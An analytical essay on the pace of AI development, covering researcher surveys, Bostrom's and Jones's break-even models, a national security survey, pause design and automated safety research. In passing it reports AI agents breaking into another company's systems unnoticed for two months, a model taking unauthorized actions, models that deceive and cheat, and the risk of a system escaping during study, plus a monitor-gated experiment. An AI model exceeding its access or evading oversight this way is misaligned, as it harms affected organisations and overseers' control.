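The 3% is a narrow count, since another 4% named alignment and control, and smaller groups mentioned advanced AI, safety in general or people losing their power to act. Together these make up about 12% of the sample at most. About 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Even if that 40% included everyone in the 12%, at least seven in ten of those who disagreed named some other main worry or none. Fear of losing control of AI therefore can't have been the main reason for most of them, though it may have been a second or third worry for many.

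Researchers also seldom raised speed without a prompt. Only 1.6% named rapid development as their chief worry, and 1% worried that progress might stall.

Other surveys find a similar range. Playtech reports that most of the Cybernews respondents saw the major risks in how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society, but 64% also found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts chose their top three concerns from 24 risks. Only 27% chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale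 damage to democracy or privacy. All of these could justify caution even if no one expected human extinction.

The best evidence on motives comes from people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Most did not expect an apocalypse, and almost none had much hope that the pause would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

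They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said it was bad engineering for companies to release systems they didn't understand, and that nobody would accept "move fast and break things" from a railway. Others worried about fraud, weapons, unemployment, or a few companies becoming more powerful than most states. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction, and thought even a 1% chance would be reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

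Despite these differences, everyone interviewed agreed that AI was developing too fast. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed. The signatories who replied to the two students may also differ from those who didn't. But even a small sample can show that people signed for varied reasons, so a signature does not necessarily mean agreement with the letter's argument.

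Many researchers also see great risks and great benefits at once. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method called latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, along with those of a comparable survey of the public:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
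| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The ambivalent group, the largest among scientists, is the hardest to place in the debate about pace because its members have reasons both to hurry and to wait. Their choice depends on how they weigh these reasons and whether they think waiting would reduce the risk. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also found mixed views, with 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. A high risk estimate therefore does not reliably indicate general pessimism about AI.

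### Employers and interests

Critics often attribute a person's view on pace to their employer. The surveys only modestly support this. Field's sample included too few people from industry to test it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate, 5%, for the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome. The University College London survey found that industry researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that about the same share of academic and industry researchers named existential risk as their chief worry.

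A question about training data is a better test of whether financial interest shapes researchers' opinions, because companies would save money if they could use any public text or image freely. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators, compared with 47% of academics. The gap would probably be wider if financial interest had a strong influence. The result is weaker evidence about senior staff at frontier companies, who often hold valuable shares and were probably a small part of the sample.

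LeCun and others suspect that company leaders want rules to protect their own position. But a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that companies feared a winner-take-all contest and were unlikely to pause, partly because they didn't trust one another to do the same. Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, quotes Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, as saying that safety is becoming a more immediate constraint on developing leading models. A company already slowed by safety problems would gain from a rule that slowed its rivals equally, so it could want the rule for selfish reasons and still be right that everyone needs it.

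Financial interest can explain almost any position in this debate. Anthropic might ask for a slowdown to protect its lead, or release a stronger model to increase revenue. Because a financial motive could explain either action, it is weak evidence about whether anyone is sincere and no evidence about whether they are right.

Actions that require a personal sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned to warn about the race. He also wrote that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times Australia. If so, their public warnings understate their worry rather than exaggerate it for publicity. But this is one former employee's account, and outsiders cannot check private conversations.

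Safety organisations have interests too, since alarm about AI can bring them money and influence. O'Donovan and colleagues note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts surveys. They say the framing of the surveys undermines the findings, because it treats researchers as able to predict the future and asks them for a probability of extinction. Wording can greatly change such answers. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included examples of unlikely events.

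This is a stronger objection to the extinction estimates than to the results on pace. AI Impacts offered equal numbers of faster and slower options, and in 2023 slightly more people chose faster, which is not the result a group seeking support for a slowdown would want. Field's survey is more open to the objection, because a safety fellowship funded it and Field writes that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". O'Donovan and colleagues also have a position. They want policymakers to focus on present concerns instead of speculating about future risks. A question that allows only one worry suits that position, just as a direct question about extinction suits AI Impacts.

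Even a large and well-measured gap between company researchers and academics would not show that employers change people's minds. People who are optimistic about AI are presumably more likely to join AI companies, and people who are frightened of it are more likely to become safety researchers or leave. Separating these effects would require asking the same researchers about pace before and after they changed jobs. Josh Engels, for example, moved from Google DeepMind to METR and then wrote that he thought people needed more time, but he may already have thought so at DeepMind.

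## Weighing delayed benefits against reduced risk

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths in the meantime, but the delay could also save lives by making extinction less likely. Simple arithmetic can show how much a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, but not whether it would lower the risk at all.

### The break-even point

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths from the day it arrived. If *N* people are alive, delaying it by a year costs 0.0075*fN* lives. If the delay also lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p*, it saves Δ*p* × *N* lives on average. The two are equal when

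$$\Delta p = 0.0075f$$

If AI prevented every death (*f* = 1), a year's delay would allow about 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. If AI prevented a fifth of deaths (*f* = 0.2), the delay would allow about 12 million such deaths, and a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough to offset them.

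This rules out some combinations of views. Yann LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe below 1%. Eliminating a 1% risk of extinction would justify a delay of at most 16 months at *f* = 1. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should accept a year's delay even if it removes only 1/67 of that risk. By the same calculation, Matthew Barnett is right to refuse a ten-year delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk if AI would prevent more than about 13% of deaths. But his figure of nearly a billion deaths during such a delay is too high, since about 620 million people would die in ten years at the present rate.

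The calculation treats all deaths as equally bad, but many of the people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years on average, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point at *f* = 1 would fall to about 0.19 percentage points. If AI ended ageing, this adjustment would disappear, because old and young people alike would have centuries of life to lose.

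The calculation also leaves out illness, income, freedom, and AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone. And it assumes that AI would immediately save lives at its full rate, which is unlikely if new treatments need trials.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If their lives together count *k* times as much as the lives of people now alive, extinction is 1 + *k* times as bad as it would be if only people now alive counted, and a correspondingly smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a delay.

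| Value of future lives, relative to people now alive | Break-even reduction at *f* = 1 | At *f* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points | 0.15 points |
| Equal | 0.375 points | 0.075 points |
| 99 times as much | 0.0075 points | 0.0015 points |

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with what seems to be an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives.

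The stars will last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny part of the possible future that extinction would eliminate. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. To break even, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by only one part in a billion.

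This result depends on the future being very long. If humanity still faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year after AI arrived, it could expect to last only about 1,000 years. If each future year were equally valuable, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then be worth about ten years of delay.

Delaying AI also prolongs any other extinction risk that AI would remove. If AI would eliminate a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, for example, a year's delay would have to lower the extinction risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. This holds however highly one values future people, because extinction by pandemic would also prevent their lives. To anyone who cares mostly about the distant future, extinction risks therefore matter much more than the medical benefits of AI.

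Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which the only people who matter are those who exist now or will exist regardless of our choices. He argued that someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety, since living people might die of old age before technology could save them. In a 2026 paper, he works out how to balance the two.

### Risky surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have dangerous surgery. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die in the meantime. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because people will still die if they never build superintelligence.

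He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people would otherwise live another 40 years on average. A successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

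$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

It also depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom later discounts future years at 3% a year, which lowers the limit for the same 1,400-year case from 97% to about 44%. Many people would still refuse such a gamble. Bostrom says that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

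Waiting is a third option. To find the best launch date, Bostrom calculates the expected remaining years of life, *E*, for a launch after *t* years:

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, *p*₀ the risk of a launch today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best wait is

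$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no wait at all if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom's values for the death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400, give these results:

| Risk of a launch today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
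| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate or slow rate. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and it usually gains too little if safety hardly improves. Rates of reduction are given as shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%.

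One of Bostrom's simplifications makes his model favour launching too early. His death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. He chose it to match 40 years of remaining life, but most people die towards the end of those years, and the best launch date depends on how many would die during the next year of waiting. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months with his death rate and about 11 years with the actual one. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but even a rate of 1% gives more than eight years.

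### A pause near the end

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time until somebody can build AGI from a deliberate pause before putting it into full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Progress would then slow as the easy problems ran out. In many cases the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for between a few months and a few years.

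Another version includes safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing extinction has a 20% chance of failing each test, so a few passes cannot prove it safe, but repeated failures are a good reason to wait longer. The best plan is then a rule for how long to wait given the test results, rather than a fixed date.

In these models, AI itself is dangerous mainly when people launch it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Bostrom allows for a higher death rate during the pause, because near-AGI systems might help people make weapons or start wars. He finds that this makes the best pause shorter. But if a system might escape while researchers study it, hurrying to build it looks much less attractive.

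He also concedes that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, but gives no probability for it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Jack Clark of Anthropic reads it much the same way, but without the hostility. In *Import AI 445* (2026), he summarised it under the headline that superintelligence could extend lives, "so we should go for it".

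Both readings go further than Bostrom does. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good and nobody fully controls the date. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis focused on extinction risk but left it out for length. When commenters there questioned his focus on existing people, he replied that he would not argue that this was the correct view or the one he endorses overall. He has therefore not retracted *Astronomical Waste*, which differs from the online paper mainly in whose interests it counts.

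### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that an economics journal published in 2024, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for higher living standards. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but also carries a constant chance δ of ending humanity each year. People choose *T*, the number of years to use it. If *c*₀ is consumption today and *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*, they should maximise

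$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{0.1T}\right)$$

In Jones's model, expected welfare depends on the chance of survival and how well the survivors live. The model implies that people should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by δ, the yearly existential risk from AI. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

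The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often describe this curvature of utility with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Curvature (γ) | Yearly extinction risk | Years of using AI | Consumption compared with today | Total extinction risk |
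|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

With γ = 1 and a 1% yearly risk, the value of a year of life has to rise from 6 to 10 before people should stop. For that to happen, the logarithm of consumption must rise by 4, which means consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, during which humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop immediately.

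The ceiling on utility explains why higher values of γ make people much more cautious. In Jones's model with γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even a machine that gave everyone infinite wealth would be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the limit is about one in 13.

Longer life changes this because another year of healthy life can still be worth a lot to a richer person, who gets less and less from another holiday, and because extinction takes away years of life too. Jones finds that if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, people may accept large extinction risks even with γ of 2 or more. Bostrom's first formula gives a rough idea of how large. If AI doubled remaining life from 40 years to 80, someone who cared only about years of life would accept a risk of up to 50%.

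Whether to risk extinction for growth therefore depends largely on whether AI would extend life. Barnett and Bostrom assume that AI would do a lot for medicine. But someone who expects mainly cheaper goods and faster software has little reason to accept even a few per cent risk of extinction, unless they value wealth almost without limit.

Jones's model is a poor guide to a temporary slowdown. It covers how far to go with AI rather than when to start, and because its yearly risk never falls, waiting gains nothing. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds considerations such as safety progress during a pause. According to an August 2025 update, a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and some pauses are worthwhile under the corrected code. Jones's slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), also list his later paper on how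 much to spend on reducing the risk. If spending could lower the risk cheaply, people would have options besides accepting it or giving up the growth.

### Where national security specialists draw the line

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They asked the specialists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and how high a risk of catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading the world in AI.

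Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for the most risk they thought society should accept, and 16% chose the same range for both. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) publicised the combined figure of 61% without mentioning that it covers only about half the sample. The 61% is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part.

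Respondents disagreed widely about the acceptable level of risk. The largest group, 35%, put it below 1%, while 12% put it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to give a figure.

Almost nine in ten respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The think tank found respondents through professional contacts and their recommendations. Of the 350 people it invited, 111 completed the survey, all based in the United States. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people with a particular interest in AI risk may be overrepresented. According to the press release, the think tank partnered with the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the report's four authors work. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, supported the project. The think tank also calls that institute a partner on its summary page, *AI and the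 Future of National Security*.

The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that readers should keep this timing in mind. The incident might have made respondents more worried, but nobody has repeated the survey to find out.

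Someone in the 61% could still oppose an American slowdown. The first question covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, so a respondent might think the total risk unacceptable but expect it to rise if the United States fell behind China. The result shows that many of these specialists think AI is too dangerous by their own standards, but it doesn't show what they want to do about it.

Their standards also seem to differ from those in the break-even calculation. A 1% chance of 10 million deaths is 100,000 deaths on average, fewer than the number of people who now die each day. Yet more than a third of respondents wouldn't accept even that chance for the sake of AI leadership. They may have had much larger catastrophes in mind, and the question didn't include medical benefits. But they may also think that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent the same number of deaths.

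### Guesses in exact formulas

The most common objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the probabilities. Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and the choice between them decides whether his log-utility planner uses AI for 40 years or not at all. The break-even rule depends on how much a year's delay would change the risk, which is even harder to estimate. Experts' estimates of the total risk range from below 1% to above 90%, so nobody could credibly claim to have measured a change of 0.75 percentage points.

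Even without the calculation, anyone who supports or opposes a delay is implicitly judging whether it would reduce risk enough to be worthwhile. The formula shows what they have to believe, and it is most useful when the answer is far from the threshold. If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, a delay is clearly worthwhile for people now alive, even after any plausible correction to the death rate. If the work would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the answer depends on *f* and on how much future people count.

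### Who gains, who loses and who agreed

Benefits and risks also fall on different people, which an average doesn't show. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. Healthy young people in rich countries can more easily wait. Jones's model suggests something similar about income, since extra consumption is worth more to poor people and so could justify a bigger risk.

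According to Bostrom, giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour speed. Treating a life of about 70 years as complete would favour going slower, because the young would then have far more to lose from an early disaster than the old would have to gain from a cure. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

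However, the poor gain from an early launch only if benefits such as new treatments reach them. So *f* could be close to 1 in rich countries and much lower elsewhere, while extinction would kill everyone. An old person may also care more about a grandchild's future than about living longer.

The company leaders who decide also have unusual incentives, because they could gain money and fame from being first but would share the risk of extinction with eight billion others. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. He worried that better safety methods might not always reduce the danger, since they could persuade such people to go ahead.

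Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient risks his own life and can refuse the operation, even if it would probably lengthen his life. A company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused. If this objection holds, raising average life expectancy doesn't give the company a right to proceed.

Supporters of speed can answer that delay is also imposed on people, since someone dying of cancer has not agreed to wait for a cure. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out both choices. The objection is more persuasive if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even reduction at *f* = 1 falls from 0.75 points to 0.075, even if future generations are given no weight.

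Governments already allow some activities that endanger people who never agreed to them, such as flying aircraft over towns. The public can change the laws that permit them, and governments usually keep the risk to bystanders far below the levels in these models. Public authorisation is a more realistic standard than unanimous consent, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* includes a version of it, strong public support. Voters could choose speed over caution. But a vote in the US Congress would represent only Americans, and about 96% of the people at risk live elsewhere.

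## Whether a slower pace would make AI safer

A delay makes AI safer only if people can do something useful with the time. In November, Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate for companies racing to superintelligence.

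If Amodei is right that care lowers the risk, the risk depends mainly on how much safety work people finish before each rise in capability. A company could double that amount by advancing capabilities half as fast, or by keeping the same pace and doubling its safety effort. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest when more money and staff can't speed up the safety work.

### What extra time could buy

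Some safety research takes a fixed amount of calendar time. To learn whether an agent goes wrong in the third week of a project, researchers have to let it run for three weeks. Suppose a thorough study of a model takes four months. If new models arrive every six months, researchers finish each study before the next model appears. If new models arrive every two months, the model is two generations old by the end of the study. Extra staff could study more models at once but couldn't make each study much shorter.

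Studying a model before it helps build the next one could keep faults from spreading to later models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, one or two months apart. OpenAI took two months to notice that its agents were breaking into other systems. At Anthropic's rate, a fault that stayed hidden that long could pass into the next one or two models. A mandatory wait like the one Amodei proposes would help if evaluators can find serious faults in that time.

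Companies have described improving security in more detail than any other use of the extra time. During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally work on initial training switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

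Anthropic later put off training its next model. Amodei says the delay let the company put more staff on security and monitoring and helped it fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. A more informative measure would be how long a team of hired attackers needed to break in before and after the repairs.

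The delay freed some people who already understand Anthropic's training systems. Anthropic could also have hired more security engineers without delaying anything, but people with that knowledge are hard to find at short notice. The criteria for returning to normal work are a good idea because they tie the length of a pause to results, though outsiders would need to see them to judge how demanding they were.

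Laws and institutions also take time to develop. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" while policy was "moving very slowly", according to The Next Web. Two days later, the White House used its national security powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Governments can evidently act fast with existing powers, but an order about users' nationality doesn't improve how companies test models. New powers usually require legislation. Punto Informatico suggests that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, might be more likely to pass an AI law, though President Trump could veto it. A delay of a few months would be much more useful if Congress passed a law in that time.

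People could also waste the extra time. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if "we used that time to advance alignment". Biologists set an encouraging precedent in 1974, when they voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. But they had a definite task that they could complete with a few months of work, and aligning superintelligence may be neither as well defined nor as quick.

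### The jump after a pause

One objection to pausing is that it could make progress more sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, explains that gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems. If computing power or methods pile up during a pause, the first system built afterwards could be much stronger than anything people have studied.

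Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, an estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty. If every company stops training for a year but keeps buying chips and improving its methods, the first run after the pause could use five times as much computation as the last run before it. Each unit of computation would also achieve three times as much, so the effective increase would be 15-fold.

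Without a pause, companies releasing four new models a year would roughly double the effective computation with each one. A pause on training alone would replace those four doublings with one 15-fold jump, without delaying any model due after the pause.

The result changes if other things slow down too. Let *G* be the normal yearly growth in effective computation, here 15, and *J* the growth that happens during a one-year pause. If growth then returns to its old rate, the lasting delay in years is

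$$D = 1-\frac{\ln J}{\ln G}$$

| What happens during the year | Growth in available computation | Gain from better methods | Jump in the first run (*J*) | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only training stops | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | None |
| Training stops and chip investment falls | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 4 months |
| Training and research on methods stop | 5 times | None | 5 times | 5 months |
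| Training and research on methods stop, and chip investment falls | 2 times | None | 2 times | 9 months |
| Everything stops, including new chips | None | None | No jump | 12 months |

Companies would probably invest somewhat less in chips if they couldn't train new models, because they buy chips partly in the hope of selling better models. But they also need chips to run existing models, so the drop might be small. Research on methods would slow too, because researchers test ideas by training models. They could still run small experiments.

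Recent evidence makes it more important for a pause to cover research on methods as well as training. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. A pause on training alone would not cover these efficiency gains, and researchers could keep using existing models to find better methods during the pause.

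Governments could avoid a sudden jump by ending the pause in steps. They could limit the first training run to twice the effective computation of the last run before the pause, test the result, and then allow another doubling. Four doublings would cover the 15-fold increase. Regulators would have to keep enforcing limits after the pause formally ended, while companies with idle chips pressed for their removal.

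### The 2023 exchange

After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, made one of the most detailed cases against pausing. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) predicted that alignment research would enter another "winter" during a pause, and that plausible but false ideas would become accepted without new experiments to refute them. She thought this had happened before, and gave as an example the comparison between AI training and evolution, which MIRI still relies on.

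Defenders of a pause disputed both Belrose's view of alignment and her assumptions about politics. One described a pause as a stop-gap that would give governments time to agree on stronger international regulation, which Belrose supported. She replied that an agreement might not follow, and that people had to consider whether a pause without one would be worse than nothing. She also opposed a global pause.

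Others argued that training might only teach a system to play a nicer character, without changing its real goals. Belrose answered that having a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations. On this view, researchers can judge whether training has worked by testing how well the good behaviour carries over.

A commenter on Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire guest post*, a later version of the essay, argued that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so people who accept that AI carries a significant one can't put the whole burden of proof on the cautious side. The commenter thought the main question was whether other countries would join a pause. Astral Codex Ten adds that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one could give less careful developers an advantage.

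Belrose's prediction of a winter is less convincing now than it was in 2023. Researchers have models that deceive, cheat and coordinate attacks, and they could probably learn from these for years during a pause on building stronger ones. But her argument is still a serious objection to a very long halt. If MIRI is right that the worst problems appear only in more powerful systems, researchers couldn't observe those problems in today's models.

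Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano took positions in between. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in October 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a partial pause. He wanted developers to commit in advance to stopping if tests found dangerous capabilities that they couldn't protect against. Christiano wrote the same month that a global, well-enforced pause that also covered some chip production could significantly reduce the risk. He thought a pause only on large training runs in the West would have more mixed effects, because hardware would accumulate and development might move to countries with laxer rules. Of the options in the table above, he would prefer something close to the last row and doubt the value of the first.

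### When a pause would help most

Some people who doubt the value of an early pause would still want one shortly before AI becomes dangerous. A pause depends on political support and a lead over rivals, and both can run out. A developer that can stop for only six months should therefore choose the six months in which its researchers will learn most. As in Bostrom's models, those months probably come late, when researchers can study a system much like the dangerous one. By this reasoning, a six-month pause in 2023 would have used up a scarce opportunity to pause, because researchers would have been studying GPT-4 rather than a system closer to the dangerous one.

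It is hard to know when the dangerous point is near. In November, OpenAI published figures linking how well its models predict text to new abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 (lower is better), and that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. After an upgrade, a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another.

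Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A developer that waited for the last safe moment to pause could easily miss it.

Faster progress also leaves less warning. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled (the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate). At that pace, a warning sign that would once have appeared four months before the danger would now appear about two months before it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Even so, two months is very little time to negotiate a pause from scratch, which is a good reason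 to start preparing early, even for a pause that would come late. Christiano's current view is that developers should slow down now so that they can slow down sharply later, which partly addresses this problem.

### Automated safety research

Extra time might be less necessary if AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this in August on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

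Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. If a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. An evaluator then ran three to five safety tests and calculated, for each one, how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

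$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test alone. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

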